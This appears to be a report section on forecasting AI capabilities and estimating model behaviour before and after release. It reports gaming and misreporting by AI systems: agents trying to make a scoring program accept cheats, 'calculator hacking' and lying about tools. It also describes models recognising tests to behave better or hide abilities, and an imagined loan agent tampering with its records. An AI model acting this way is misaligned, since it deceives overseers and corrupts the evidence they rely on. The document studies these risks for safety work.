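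METR's measure is reliable only up to 16 hours, a limit it reached soon after the test with Opus 4.6. Starting from 12 hours in February 2026, it would pass that limit in about five weeks if it doubled every 89 days, or about twelve weeks if it doubled every 207 days. By early October, the two trends give about 79 and 27 hours, a threefold difference, but METR's tasks are too short to show which is closer.

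Harder tests solve this problem, but their results can't be compared directly with earlier ones. When METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while those for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 rose by 55 and 11 per cent. This shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 to 131 days, although the models had not changed.

*Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models' results on the two versions. When two models' results differed by a factor of 2 on the old version, they differed by a factor of about 2.3 on the new one. An analyst who combined early models' results on the old version with later models' results on the new one would mistake part of this difference between versions for faster progress. Results on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, are also difficult to combine,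 because whether the gap between them looks constant depends on the mathematical scale the analyst chooses.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into a single scale of capability, so that progress can still be measured after models approach the top scores on individual tests. On this scale, the leading models improved by 0.55 units a year. At that rate, they would gain about 1.65 units by October 2028. The paper calls this forecast naive because it ignores what causes the trend. All the models that advanced the frontier after October 2024 were reasoning models, which shows how a new training method can change the pace.

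Older results may also be of limited use even when the record is unbroken. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared two simple ways to predict the next period's scores. Using only the latest score gave a lower average error than averaging all the earlier scores, by about a third with yearly data and a fifth with monthly data. A bank predicting how its supplier's next model will perform should therefore at least start from the current model's results, although this method cannot predict any improvement.

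### Using people as a guide

Steinhardt's second starting point is to list what people can do that machines cannot, and to expect later systems to learn it. This can identify an ability before there is any trend to extend. For example, people easily recognise when a word has two meanings, so a forecaster using this method would have expected a later model to do so too, even though GPT-3 failed.

Comparing models with people doesn't show when models will gain an ability, and it can be wrong about which abilities go together. A person who can complete a difficult programming task in a day can usually also plan a meeting, but a model's abilities are more uneven. METR expects models' time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. A list of human abilities also leaves out things that no person can do, such as copying oneself a thousand times and sharing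 each discovery with every copy.

Steinhardt warns that reasoning about AI from human behaviour is persuasive but has a mixed record at best. One reader of his essay argued that people who expected AI to resemble the brain had been right about the success of neural networks. Another replied that changes people can't see can make image classifiers confidently mislabel a picture, so the classifiers must process information very differently from people.

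### Thought experiments and scenarios

The third starting point is to imagine what a system would do if it pursued its goal perfectly. The best-known example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximiser, an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Thought experiments can reveal problems that no existing system has and that a comparison with people would not suggest.

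If the bank rewards its loan agent for applications that officers approve without changes, for instance, a perfect optimiser might learn to present doubtful figures in the way officers are least likely to question. Testers can design a test for this before any agent has been seen doing it. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents similarly tried to make the scoring program accept cheats. Imagining a perfect optimiser helps people anticipate this kind of behaviour, but not when it will happen or how often.

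Thought experiments also tend to get details wrong. Steinhardt observes that early ones imagined a single AI far more powerful than any other technology, whereas he expected many systems with a range of abilities. He also thinks that people who reason from ideal optimisers pay too little attention to how neural networks learn, and are too pessimistic as a result. In *More Is Different for AI*, his summary of the series, he argues that we can learn a lot about later systems from well-chosen experiments on current ones.

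One of his own thought experiments concerns agents that learn mainly from the text they read while working, instead of during training. Their behaviour might then depend less on what developers rewarded in training and could change quickly. This is a problem for launch tests, because a new agent hasn't yet had the experiences that will later influence it. The bank could test for this by giving an agent several months of simulated records before checking how it behaves.

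A scenario adds dates to a thought experiment, so people can later check it. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, gave dates that were too early, whereas the old METR trend and the forecast for unwritten reasoning gave dates that were too late. Because forecasts have been wrong in both directions, the bank can't correct them just by making every date earlier. A scenario that gets the order of events right but their speed wrong can still be useful for deciding what to prepare for.

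In *Anchor Weights for ML*, Steinhardt suggests forecasting from several starting points at once, as successful forecasters usually do. He gives current machine learning a weight of 4, complex systems such as economies and ecosystems 3, thought experiments 2, and humans only 0.3, because they are a single example. He rejects giving either current systems or thought experiments five or more times as much weight as the other.

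These numbers are one researcher's judgment, and a commenter objected that the right weights depend on the question, which seems correct. The bank should rely mainly on recent measurements to estimate how many more steps the loan agent will manage next year. It should give more weight to thought experiments when considering whether the agent might one day tamper with the records used to judge it, because a weaker agent's clean record is little evidence of how a stronger one will behave.

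## How well can a new model's behaviour be estimated before release?

Once a supplier has trained a model, its developers can test it directly instead of predicting its abilities from smaller models. But they still have to estimate from a limited number of tests how often it will misbehave in a much larger number of real conversations. The bank has the same problem on a smaller scale when its supplier offers a new model for the loan agent.

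### Why ordinary tests miss rare failures

Suppose that a model makes a serious mistake once in a million uses, at random. The chance that 10,000 tests reveal it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 1 per cent

If a model makes a particular mistake in one of every million uses on average, its developer should expect about 1,000 such mistakes in a billion uses. If the model passes all 10,000 tests, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would allow up to about 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The developer would need to run about three million tests to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-million failure at least once.

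How much this rare mistake matters depends on how many requests the system handles. A bank that handles 50 applications a week has about a 0.3 per cent chance of seeing it in a year, while a supplier that handles a billion requests will see it many times. Attackers can also make a rare failure common by searching for the requests that cause it.

### Extending the line from the worst test results

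*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to get more information from tests that a model passes. A model's answers vary between attempts, so it may refuse a dangerous request 999 times and comply once. A single test would probably record a refusal. Jones and colleagues instead measure the request's *elicitation probability*, the chance that it produces the unwanted behaviour, which is 0.1 per cent in this example.

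Their forecast has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of every test request.
2. Convert each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of its rarity. Among 1,000 requests, the highest score stands for roughly one request in 1,000, and the tenth highest for one in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to these points and extend it to the number of requests expected after release.

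Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a nearly straight line for many distributions. Suppose that one request in 100 has a p of at least 0.01 per cent, and one in 1,000 has a p of at least 0.1 per cent. The line then gives:

| Rarity of the request | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.01% | Measured |
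| 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2.1% | Forecast |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 5.4% | Forecast |

The conversion in step 2 prevents forecasts of p from exceeding 100 per cent. If the developer instead assumed that p grows tenfold with each row, p would reach 100 per cent at one in a million and an impossible 1,000 per cent at one in ten million.

A large deployment can also be risky when each request carries little risk. If each of 500,000 requests has a one in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is over 99 per cent.

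Jones and colleagues tested the method on four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with requests for information about 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast how likely the most effective of 10,000 to 90,000 requests was to elicit that information. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72 per cent of the time. It was too low 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

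The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold. Since 72 per cent of the forecasts were within one order of magnitude, the rest must have been off by at least 3.5 orders on average. Most of these misses must have involved tiny probabilities, because the average error measured in percentage points was under two. The study's longest extrapolation was a thousandfold. Going from 10,000 tests to a billion uses is a hundred-thousandfold extrapolation, and nobody has checked one that long.

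### Why the forecast can be too low

Schwarzer and Niekum examined the same method in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026). They used 85,601 prompts labelled toxic in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They tested eleven models with 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

The method under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models. With 44 test prompts, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst. Larger models were not consistently more or less predictable. Among the Gemma 3 models, the true probability was 55 times the forecast for the smallest, 5 times for the second smallest and 246 times for the largest.

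These factors describe the worst deployment size for each model, and 44 prompts is fewer than Jones and colleagues used. In a separate analysis with 5,000 test prompts, forecasts for four of five other measures, such as the length of a reply, were too high on average. The study therefore doesn't show that the method always under-predicts, but a developer using it cannot assume that its errors will overstate the risk.

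The forecast works only if the scores stay on a straight line far beyond the tests and the tests include the kinds of request that will cause the worst failures. Suppose that 0.32 per cent of prompts come from a particularly effective attack, as in one of Schwarzer and Niekum's experiments. A random sample of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing no attack prompts, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts, however well it fits them, and the attack prompts score far above it.

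Schwarzer and Niekum designed some experiments to include this mechanism, and it explains the under-prediction in those. On the toxic prompts, the scores may also have curved upwards without any distinct new kind of request. The study does not separate the two causes.

### Can training make a model more predictable?

Schwarzer and Niekum also tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small "test" set and a large "deployment" set, forecast the deployment set's highest scores from the test set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error.

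Training can make a model's behaviour easier to predict by making that behaviour worse. In one run without restrictions on training, the forecast improved, but the highest probability of leaking a secret password rose from about 11 per cent to over 50 per cent. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked adjustments that would raise a prompt's risk. With this restriction, training cut the squared forecast error about sixtyfold in the password experiment and made leaks far less likely.

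In the first runs on real toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies, and most of the replies the researchers sampled consisted of asterisks. A penalty was supposed to keep the models close to their original behaviour, but it applied to the first token of the model's reasoning instead of the first token of its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum do not count these runs as evidence for their method.

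A gentler version, which limits how far training can change the model, worked better. It cut the squared error on toxic prompts by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 held-back sets of prompts. The models answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally. Because the error is measured on a logarithmic scale, a forecast that had been 63 times too low would typically be 10 times too low. The improvement is useful, but the researchers tested it on real prompts only with a model of 0.6 billion parameters.

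### How deployment simulation works

Extreme-value forecasts concern the worst requests. For behaviour that is uncommon but not extremely rare, developers can instead give the new model a large sample of real conversations. OpenAI calls this *deployment simulation*, and Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how the company tried it on its GPT-5 series. (The Perth hospital study was led by a different Williams.) The procedure has five steps:

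1. Choose messages at random from users' recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. Fix the instructions for an automated grader, and use it to count each kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show it is the forecast.
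5. After release, apply the same grader to real conversations with the new model and compare the results.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026: roughly 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data, and the company removed identifying information. The study left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so the results may not apply to a bank that processes payslips.

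Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of model behaviour. Some covered content that OpenAI prohibits, such as harassment or help with violence, and others covered forms of dishonesty, such as inventing facts or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Most were rare, with rates for GPT-5.4 ranging from 2 to 322 replies per 100,000.

### How accurate were the forecasts?

The easiest thing to estimate is whether a type of misbehaviour will become more or less common. OpenAI compared the simulation with its usual "challenging prompts", real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. The real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5 in 13 cases across three releases and the nine categories that both methods covered. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92 per cent) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54 per cent).

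Three of the challenging prompts' six errors concerned extremist content, which the prompts hadn't elicited from any of the models, so the prediction was no change. Without that category, the simulation would score 9 out of 10 and the prompts 7 out of 10. Part of the simulation's advantage is therefore that it can detect changes in behaviour that a small set of difficult prompts doesn't provoke. Before release, a developer can't know which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. Over all 27 cases, including small changes, the simulation was right in 20 and the prompts in 16.

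The predicted rates also correlated strongly with the real ones, at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale over 60 combinations of category and release. However, some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others, so almost any sensible forecast would do well on this measure. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that assumes nothing had changed since GPT-5.2.

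That assumption was hard to beat. Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would be more accurate overall, and it was not. It was better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was no better. It did well where rates had changed by at least a factor of 1.5, winning in 8 of 11 categories, and badly elsewhere, winning in 3 of 9. Some examples show how uneven the forecasts were (rates per 100,000 replies):

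| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

*Calculator hacking* means using a web browser tool to do arithmetic while pretending to have searched for information. The simulation predicted that it would almost disappear, but it tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. A forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of about three.

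OpenAI could reasonably use the simulation as a warning that a rate is about to change, and then investigate. These results don't support using a forecast rate on its own to decide that a model is safe enough to release.

### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations have changed since the sample was taken. To separate these two sources of error, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in the simulation on conversations from its own period of use. The difference between these results and GPT-5.4's real behaviour comes from the environment, while their difference from the original forecast comes from the change in conversations.

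The errors from the test environment and from using older conversations multiply, so they can cancel out. If the environment halves the measured rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast is right by luck. For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the largest errors. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was a difference in the software that generated the replies, which OpenAI has since fixed. With a perfect copy of the real environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

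This is encouraging, because engineers can repair a test environment but can't control what users ask. Still, the measurement covers one change of model in one product over a few months. Rates also varied while each model was in use, and the median variation was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Updates to the models' standing instructions may explain some of this. Williams and colleagues concluded that the most recent conversations may be best to sample.

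Agents are harder to simulate because their actions have effects. If the bank reran last month's applications through a new loan agent, the agent might query the credit bureau again or send a contract to a real customer. OpenAI avoids this by having another language model imitate the tools' responses. It tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its staff had used a coding agent. The imitating model had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services.

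In the test of realism, another model saw a real continuation and a simulated one and had to choose the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated one 11.6 per cent of the time when the imitator had none of these aids, and 49.5 per cent of the time when the imitator had all of them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This is good evidence that the imitation is hard for that model to detect, but not that the imitation reproduces every detail that affects an agent's behaviour.

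### How far to trust the developer's own test

OpenAI invented the method, tested it on its own models with its own graders, and used private conversations that outsiders can't check. But its researchers registered their hypotheses and forecasts on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. After the release, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real results.

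Williams and colleagues later found two mistakes in the figures for the methods they compared with the simulation. They reported both corrections, which made the simulation look worse, and no longer treat its advantage over the challenging prompts as confirmed, although the difference was still statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Using the same grader before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's errors. If the grader misses half of all invented facts, both the forecast rate and the rate measured after release will be half what they should be, and the two will still match. For dishonest behaviour, the grader also reads the model's written reasoning, so it will work less well if that reasoning becomes less informative.

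OpenAI could test its automated search for new misbehaviour on only one known case, calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The test, run after that model's release, indicated that the search would have found the behaviour beforehand. A search of real GPT-5.4 conversations found nothing new, but it could rule out only behaviour that occurred more than about once in 35,000 replies, and only if it detected every behaviour that appeared at least ten times.

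Outsiders can run a rougher version of this test. When OpenAI used 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024 in place of its own recent data, the estimated rates were typically off by a factor of 2.44, up from 1.75. The old conversations still correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9 per cent of the time. The bank may be better placed than most outsiders, because it can keep recent applications and replay them through each new model.

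### When a model recognises a test

Using real conversations also helps with the problem of *evaluation awareness*, a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. A model that recognises a test could also deliberately do badly on it to hide dangerous abilities, or behave badly because it thinks the consequences aren't real.

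Researchers measure evaluation awareness in several ways. The simplest is to look for statements such as "this is probably a test" in the model's reasoning or replies. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) uses a scale on which an automated judge gives a 10 if the model explicitly identifies a safety test and explains why it thinks so, without having been told it is one. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, calls such remarks unprompted awareness and distinguishes them from prompted awareness, a model's ability to tell tests from real use when asked.

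Unprompted remarks don't show whether a model has noticed a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer compares such remarks in tests and in real use, warns that a model's silence is not evidence that it is unaware. Measurements inside models support this warning. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones in all six models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

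Prompted awareness is easier to compare across models. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave twelve models 746 records of tests and real use, and asked up to five questions about each, such as whether it seemed to come from a benchmark. The AUROC for telling tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In all three families of commercial models, the newest model scored highest. However, a model might not consider the question unless asked, and it might not answer honestly when it is.

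Williams and colleagues applied three measures to GPT-5.2:

| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classifies the record as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in a safety test | 1.2–26.8% (safety tests only) | 0.018% |
| The model reasons about how it is being graded or overseen | 0.84–76% | 0.12% |

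On all three measures, simulated conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of real ones. This matters because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. If a model misbehaved in 2 per cent of the cases it classified as real and never in those it classified as tests, and it recognised 99 per cent of traditional tests, its misbehaviour rate in those tests would be 0.02 per cent. In real use, where it would mistake about 5 per cent of cases for tests, the rate would be 1.9 per cent. In a simulation, the rate would be 1.7 per cent if the model classified 14 per cent of cases as tests, the highest figure consistent with OpenAI's result. The example is extreme, since a model that can recognise a test when asked may never check for one while working.

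In this experiment, GPT-5.2 continued conversations that it had begun itself. A new model has to continue an older model's conversations, and the earlier replies may look unfamiliar to it. Li and colleagues found that which model had written a conversation influenced whether judges thought it was real, and conversations written by Claude models seemed more real to every judge. The effect remained after the researchers regenerated the last nine messages, so replacing only the final reply, as OpenAI does, doesn't remove it. The study compared models from different companies, and the effect may be smaller between two versions of GPT-5.

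Some tests will look like tests however realistic their details are. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* notes that many of the risks it examines arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model with this information could identify such a task as a probable test. For the same reason, such tasks will rarely appear in samples of real conversations. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, argue that safety measures based on behaviour are not robust to deceptive models, and that studying models' internal mechanisms could help.

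### Learning to forecast a model's answers

Deployment simulation estimates rates over many conversations. The bank might also want to know whether the agent's answer to a particular application is reliable. It could run the agent on that application ten times and compare the answers, but that would cost ten times as much as running it once.

In *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026), Levy, Goldberg and Stickland trained models to make this kind of prediction from a single run. Their *behaviour forecaster* starts as a copy of the model it predicts. It reads the prompt and the model's written reasoning and answer, then predicts either how likely the model is to give the same answer again or how much removing each part of the prompt would change the answer.

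The training data come from running the original model ten times on each prompt. If seven runs recommend approving a loan and three recommend refusing it, an approval matches six of the nine other runs, so its target is 0.67. A refusal matches two of the nine, so its target is 0.22. For the second kind of prediction, the researchers also remove each part of the prompt in turn and run the model ten times without it.

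Levy and colleagues tested this on mathematical problems, factual claims and logic puzzles, using two small models with about 7 billion and 2 billion parameters. Their forecasters were more accurate than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which read the same reasoning as ordinary text. The forecasters also used less than a ten-thousandth of the computation that those two models were estimated to use. The reasoning therefore contains information about a model's later behaviour that capable language models miss when they read it as text.

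This could help the bank decide which applications an officer should check. However, an agent that misreads a payslip the same way every time would get a high score, because the score measures consistency rather than accuracy. The forecaster also has to start from the original model's parameters to work well, so a bank that rents its model would need the supplier to build the forecaster. Each new model would probably need a new forecaster. Even with the same model, forecasters trained on two of the three kinds of problem needed up to 600 further training steps to adapt to the third.

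### When later use stops resembling recent use

All these methods depend on later use resembling the cases they learn from. Jones and colleagues assume that test requests and later requests come from the same distribution, but acknowledge that attackers adapt and that users find new applications for new models. Deployment simulation relies on people asking a new model roughly what they asked the old one, and a behaviour forecaster relies on new prompts resembling its training prompts.

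Schwarzer and Niekum proved that two distributions of risk can be almost identical by standard measures and still have very different worst cases if the deployment is large enough. For example, if one request in a million comes from a new type of attack that always succeeds, the overall mix of requests hardly changes, but the attack causes 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

The assumption held fairly well over the few months between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, when changes in users' conversations caused only modest errors. Williams and colleagues caution that this is not evidence about sudden changes in what a model can do or access. If the bank allows its new agent to approve loans as well as draft contracts, last month's applications contain no example of an agent approving a loan. The bank would have to invent test cases, which the agent would be more likely to recognise as tests.

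## How can a deployment be kept under review as conditions change?

If the bank lets its loan agent approve loans as well as draft contracts, the earlier test results remain true of the agent it tested but no longer show that the agent now in use is safe. The bank needs to know how it will notice such a change, which earlier conclusions the change undermines, and what it can do next.

### Evidence that expires

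Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Component Testing*, call this problem evidence decay. They argue that claims about an agent need expiry conditions, which state which changes would invalidate a claim, which warning signs count, and how much the operator must then retest. Without these conditions, a drift monitor can detect a change, but staff have no agreed way to decide whether the evidence for the system is still adequate.

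Mirto and colleagues give the example of a hospital agent that advises on medication. To prevent advice based on outdated records, the hospital requires data no more than 60 minutes old. Testers give the agent an old laboratory result to check that it withholds advice, and a monitor applies the same limit in daily use. If a result is 105 minutes old, the monitor blocks that one piece of advice. A change in the format of the laboratory data is more serious because the monitor might then read the wrong time, which voids the claim that the agent relies only on recent data. Mirto and colleagues invented the case and the limit, so the example explains the method but does not show that it prevents harm.

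The bank could write similar conditions for its loan agent:

| Claim | Tested with | A change that voids it | What to test again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reads payslips accurately | The current model and last year's payslips | The supplier replaces the model | Payslip reading, on examples that staff have checked |
| It retrieves the right credit record | The credit bureau's current software | The bureau redefines a data field | Queries with known answers |
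| Its risk estimates are calibrated | Applicants at branches | The bank accepts online applications | Estimates against the new applicants' repayments |
| It stays within its authority | An agent that only drafts contracts | The bank lets it approve loans | Whole applications, including chances to exceed its authority |

A redefined field may require an afternoon of testing, while a new model puts nearly every claim in doubt. Calibration is the hardest to recheck, because the bank needs at least a year to learn how the new applicants repay. Until then, it can restrict the agent or accept the uncertainty, but it can't renew the evidence. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) recommends giving such gaps an expiry condition and a named owner, so that somebody has to decide whether to keep accepting the risk.

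An agent's behaviour can also change without a software update. Richard and colleagues describe a hypothetical military agent that maintains a picture of operations from one officer's watch to the next. It passes on its own inferences along with what it has observed, and the next officer can't tell them apart. The agent's stored memories influence its later behaviour, but the software version stays the same, so nothing in current practice prompts a new test. Freezing the memory would remove the feature that makes the agent useful.

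One suggestion is to keep a frozen copy of the agent as it was when it passed its tests, and to run a sample of current cases through both versions. The bank would first need to know how often two runs of the frozen copy disagree. If they disagree on 4 applications in 100, 5 disagreements with the live agent would mean little, but 20 would suggest that the live agent's memory or software has changed its behaviour.

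This comparison isolates the second bracket of the formula for P(t), the effect of changes to the system. It does not capture the first bracket, because a rise in rents would make both copies' decisions equally less accurate. Drift monitors and repayment records have to cover the first bracket.

Few researchers have studied how long evidence about agents stays valid. Mirto and colleagues classified only 14 of 262 papers as mainly about this, although they gave each paper one main category, so others may touch on it. They also cite a review of 49 healthcare agents, almost all of which lacked drift detection. Expiry conditions are a sensible way to organise tests, but researchers have so far asserted their effect on failures without measuring it.

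### Approving changes in advance

American medical device regulation has a more developed procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) normally evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. Later changes generally require another submission. In 2022, Congress authorised an alternative, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a manufacturer describes future changes before the device goes on sale. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission, provided the device remains safe and effective.

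The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends three parts, whose formal names appear in *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation*:

- The *Description of Modifications* lists the planned changes, such as adding a patient's age to a model that previously used only scans.
- The *Modification Protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change, with criteria for accepting it.
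- The *Impact Assessment* weighs the benefits and risks.

Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors diagnose a lung-scarring disease called idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, has used such a plan. Its first version analysed only chest scans. The second added age, sex and a measure of lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) compared both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version identified 37 of the 83 and the old one 34. Among the 217 patients without the disease, the new version ruled it out in 191 and the old one in 188.

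Under the plan, the manufacturer had to show that the new version was not worse by 10 percentage points or more. Sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the program identifies, rose by an estimated 3.6 points (95 per cent interval −1.2 to +9.1). The update therefore passed, but the study does not show that it is an improvement. Some of the researchers work for the manufacturer.

The comparison is good at detecting damage done by the update itself. It is much less useful for detecting drift, because the patients came from records and trials assembled between 2005 and 2018. A new scanner or a different mix of patients in 2026 could make both versions perform worse without changing the result of this test.

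Small losses could also accumulate if a manufacturer compared each version only with the one before. Four updates that each lowered sensitivity by 3 points would reduce it from 41 to 29 per cent, although each loss was well within a 10-point margin. Fibresolve's plan limits this risk by also requiring each update to meet the original minimum standards, which include a sensitivity above 30 per cent.

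Most manufacturers don't use these plans. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 43 of the 794 AI-enabled devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 had one (5.4 per cent). Only 72 per cent of the plans reported all four recommended elements, counting a scheme for notifying users as the fourth. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher figure for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7 per cent). The two studies probably counted differently, because if both counts were right and comparable, only 15 of the other 626 devices would have had plans.

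Neither count measures whether plans make patients safer. The Fibresolve study covers one update to one conventional diagnostic program, and by June 2026 the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI. It is therefore unclear how well a plan could describe future changes to a language model, because its developers may fail to predict its new abilities.

A plan covers changes that the manufacturer intends and can describe. It does not by itself address changes in the hospital, and the FDA's system for reporting harm may miss those too. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 943 adverse event reports, which found that manufacturers cannot report drift through this system because gradual decline is not an adverse event. If a model that once missed 10 patients in 100 now misses 15, each missed patient may look like an ordinary error.

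### Monitoring and reassessment in EU law

The EU's AI Act addresses both kinds of change for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 72 requires providers to monitor a system's performance after it goes on the market. Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment after a *substantial modification*. This assessment is a formal check against the Act's requirements. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

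In the EU, as in the United States, a provider can describe future changes in advance. If the technical documentation from the first assessment covers a change, the provider does not need another assessment. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how detailed the description must be. Afdideh and colleagues add that no EU instrument is yet equivalent to the FDA's plan.

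The bank would probably need a new assessment before letting its drafting agent approve loans, because that would change the agent's purpose. It is less clear whether the bank would need one after a supplier's routine model upgrade. A rise in unemployment is not a modification, so only monitoring under Article 72 could detect its effects.

These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus amendments, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The earlier date applies to uses that the Act lists separately, such as credit assessment, and the later one to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Medical devices already have binding monitoring duties under a separate EU regulation. Nobody can yet measure what the AI Act's monitoring and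 reassessment achieve for the loan agent.

The American and European rules also leave manufacturers to decide which measurements should trigger an update or a return to an earlier version. Afdideh and colleagues built AEGIS, a system that turns these choices into explicit rules. It decides separately whether a hospital should install a newly trained model and whether the model already in use is at risk.

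The researchers tested AEGIS's rules on a model for predicting sepsis. The first version had a sensitivity of 0.723. After they contaminated the training data, a later version scored 0.702, still above the fixed minimum of 0.66. But the rules allowed a fall of only 0.015 from the original score, so AEGIS referred the model for clinical review. Comparing later versions with the original would also detect small losses that add up over time.

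In another test, the new model was acceptable but the old one failed on a batch of distorted records, so AEGIS approved the replacement and raised an alarm about the model in use. When more seriously corrupted data made both models fail, AEGIS rejected the replacement and raised the alarm, which would leave a hospital with no software it could safely use.

The researchers designed these failures, so the results mainly confirm that the rules work as written. AEGIS also distinguished real patients at one hospital from those at another. At the lower of its alarm thresholds, it detected the difference in every batch of at least 500 patients and raised no false alarms on batches from the original hospital. However, it detects only changes in inputs, so it misses pure concept drift. Afdideh and colleagues call it a proof of concept, and the limits it uses are illustrative.

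### Capability thresholds and the pauses of 2026

A developer can create a more capable model long before a bank or hospital decides to use it. Some developers therefore have policies that tie safeguards to measured capability. They test a model for abilities such as hacking, and if a result exceeds a set threshold, the policy requires stronger security or limits on release. These policies are designed to detect changes in C(t), which a launch test of an older model can't cover.

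OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, has a "High" and a "Critical" level. On 1 September 2026, in *Path to Astra*, the company named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. It began releasing the model two days later, but responded to the classification by restricting access to some of the model's abilities. According to Axios, only a small group of testers received the full cyber capabilities.

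Anthropic had made a stronger promise, to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but dropped it in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

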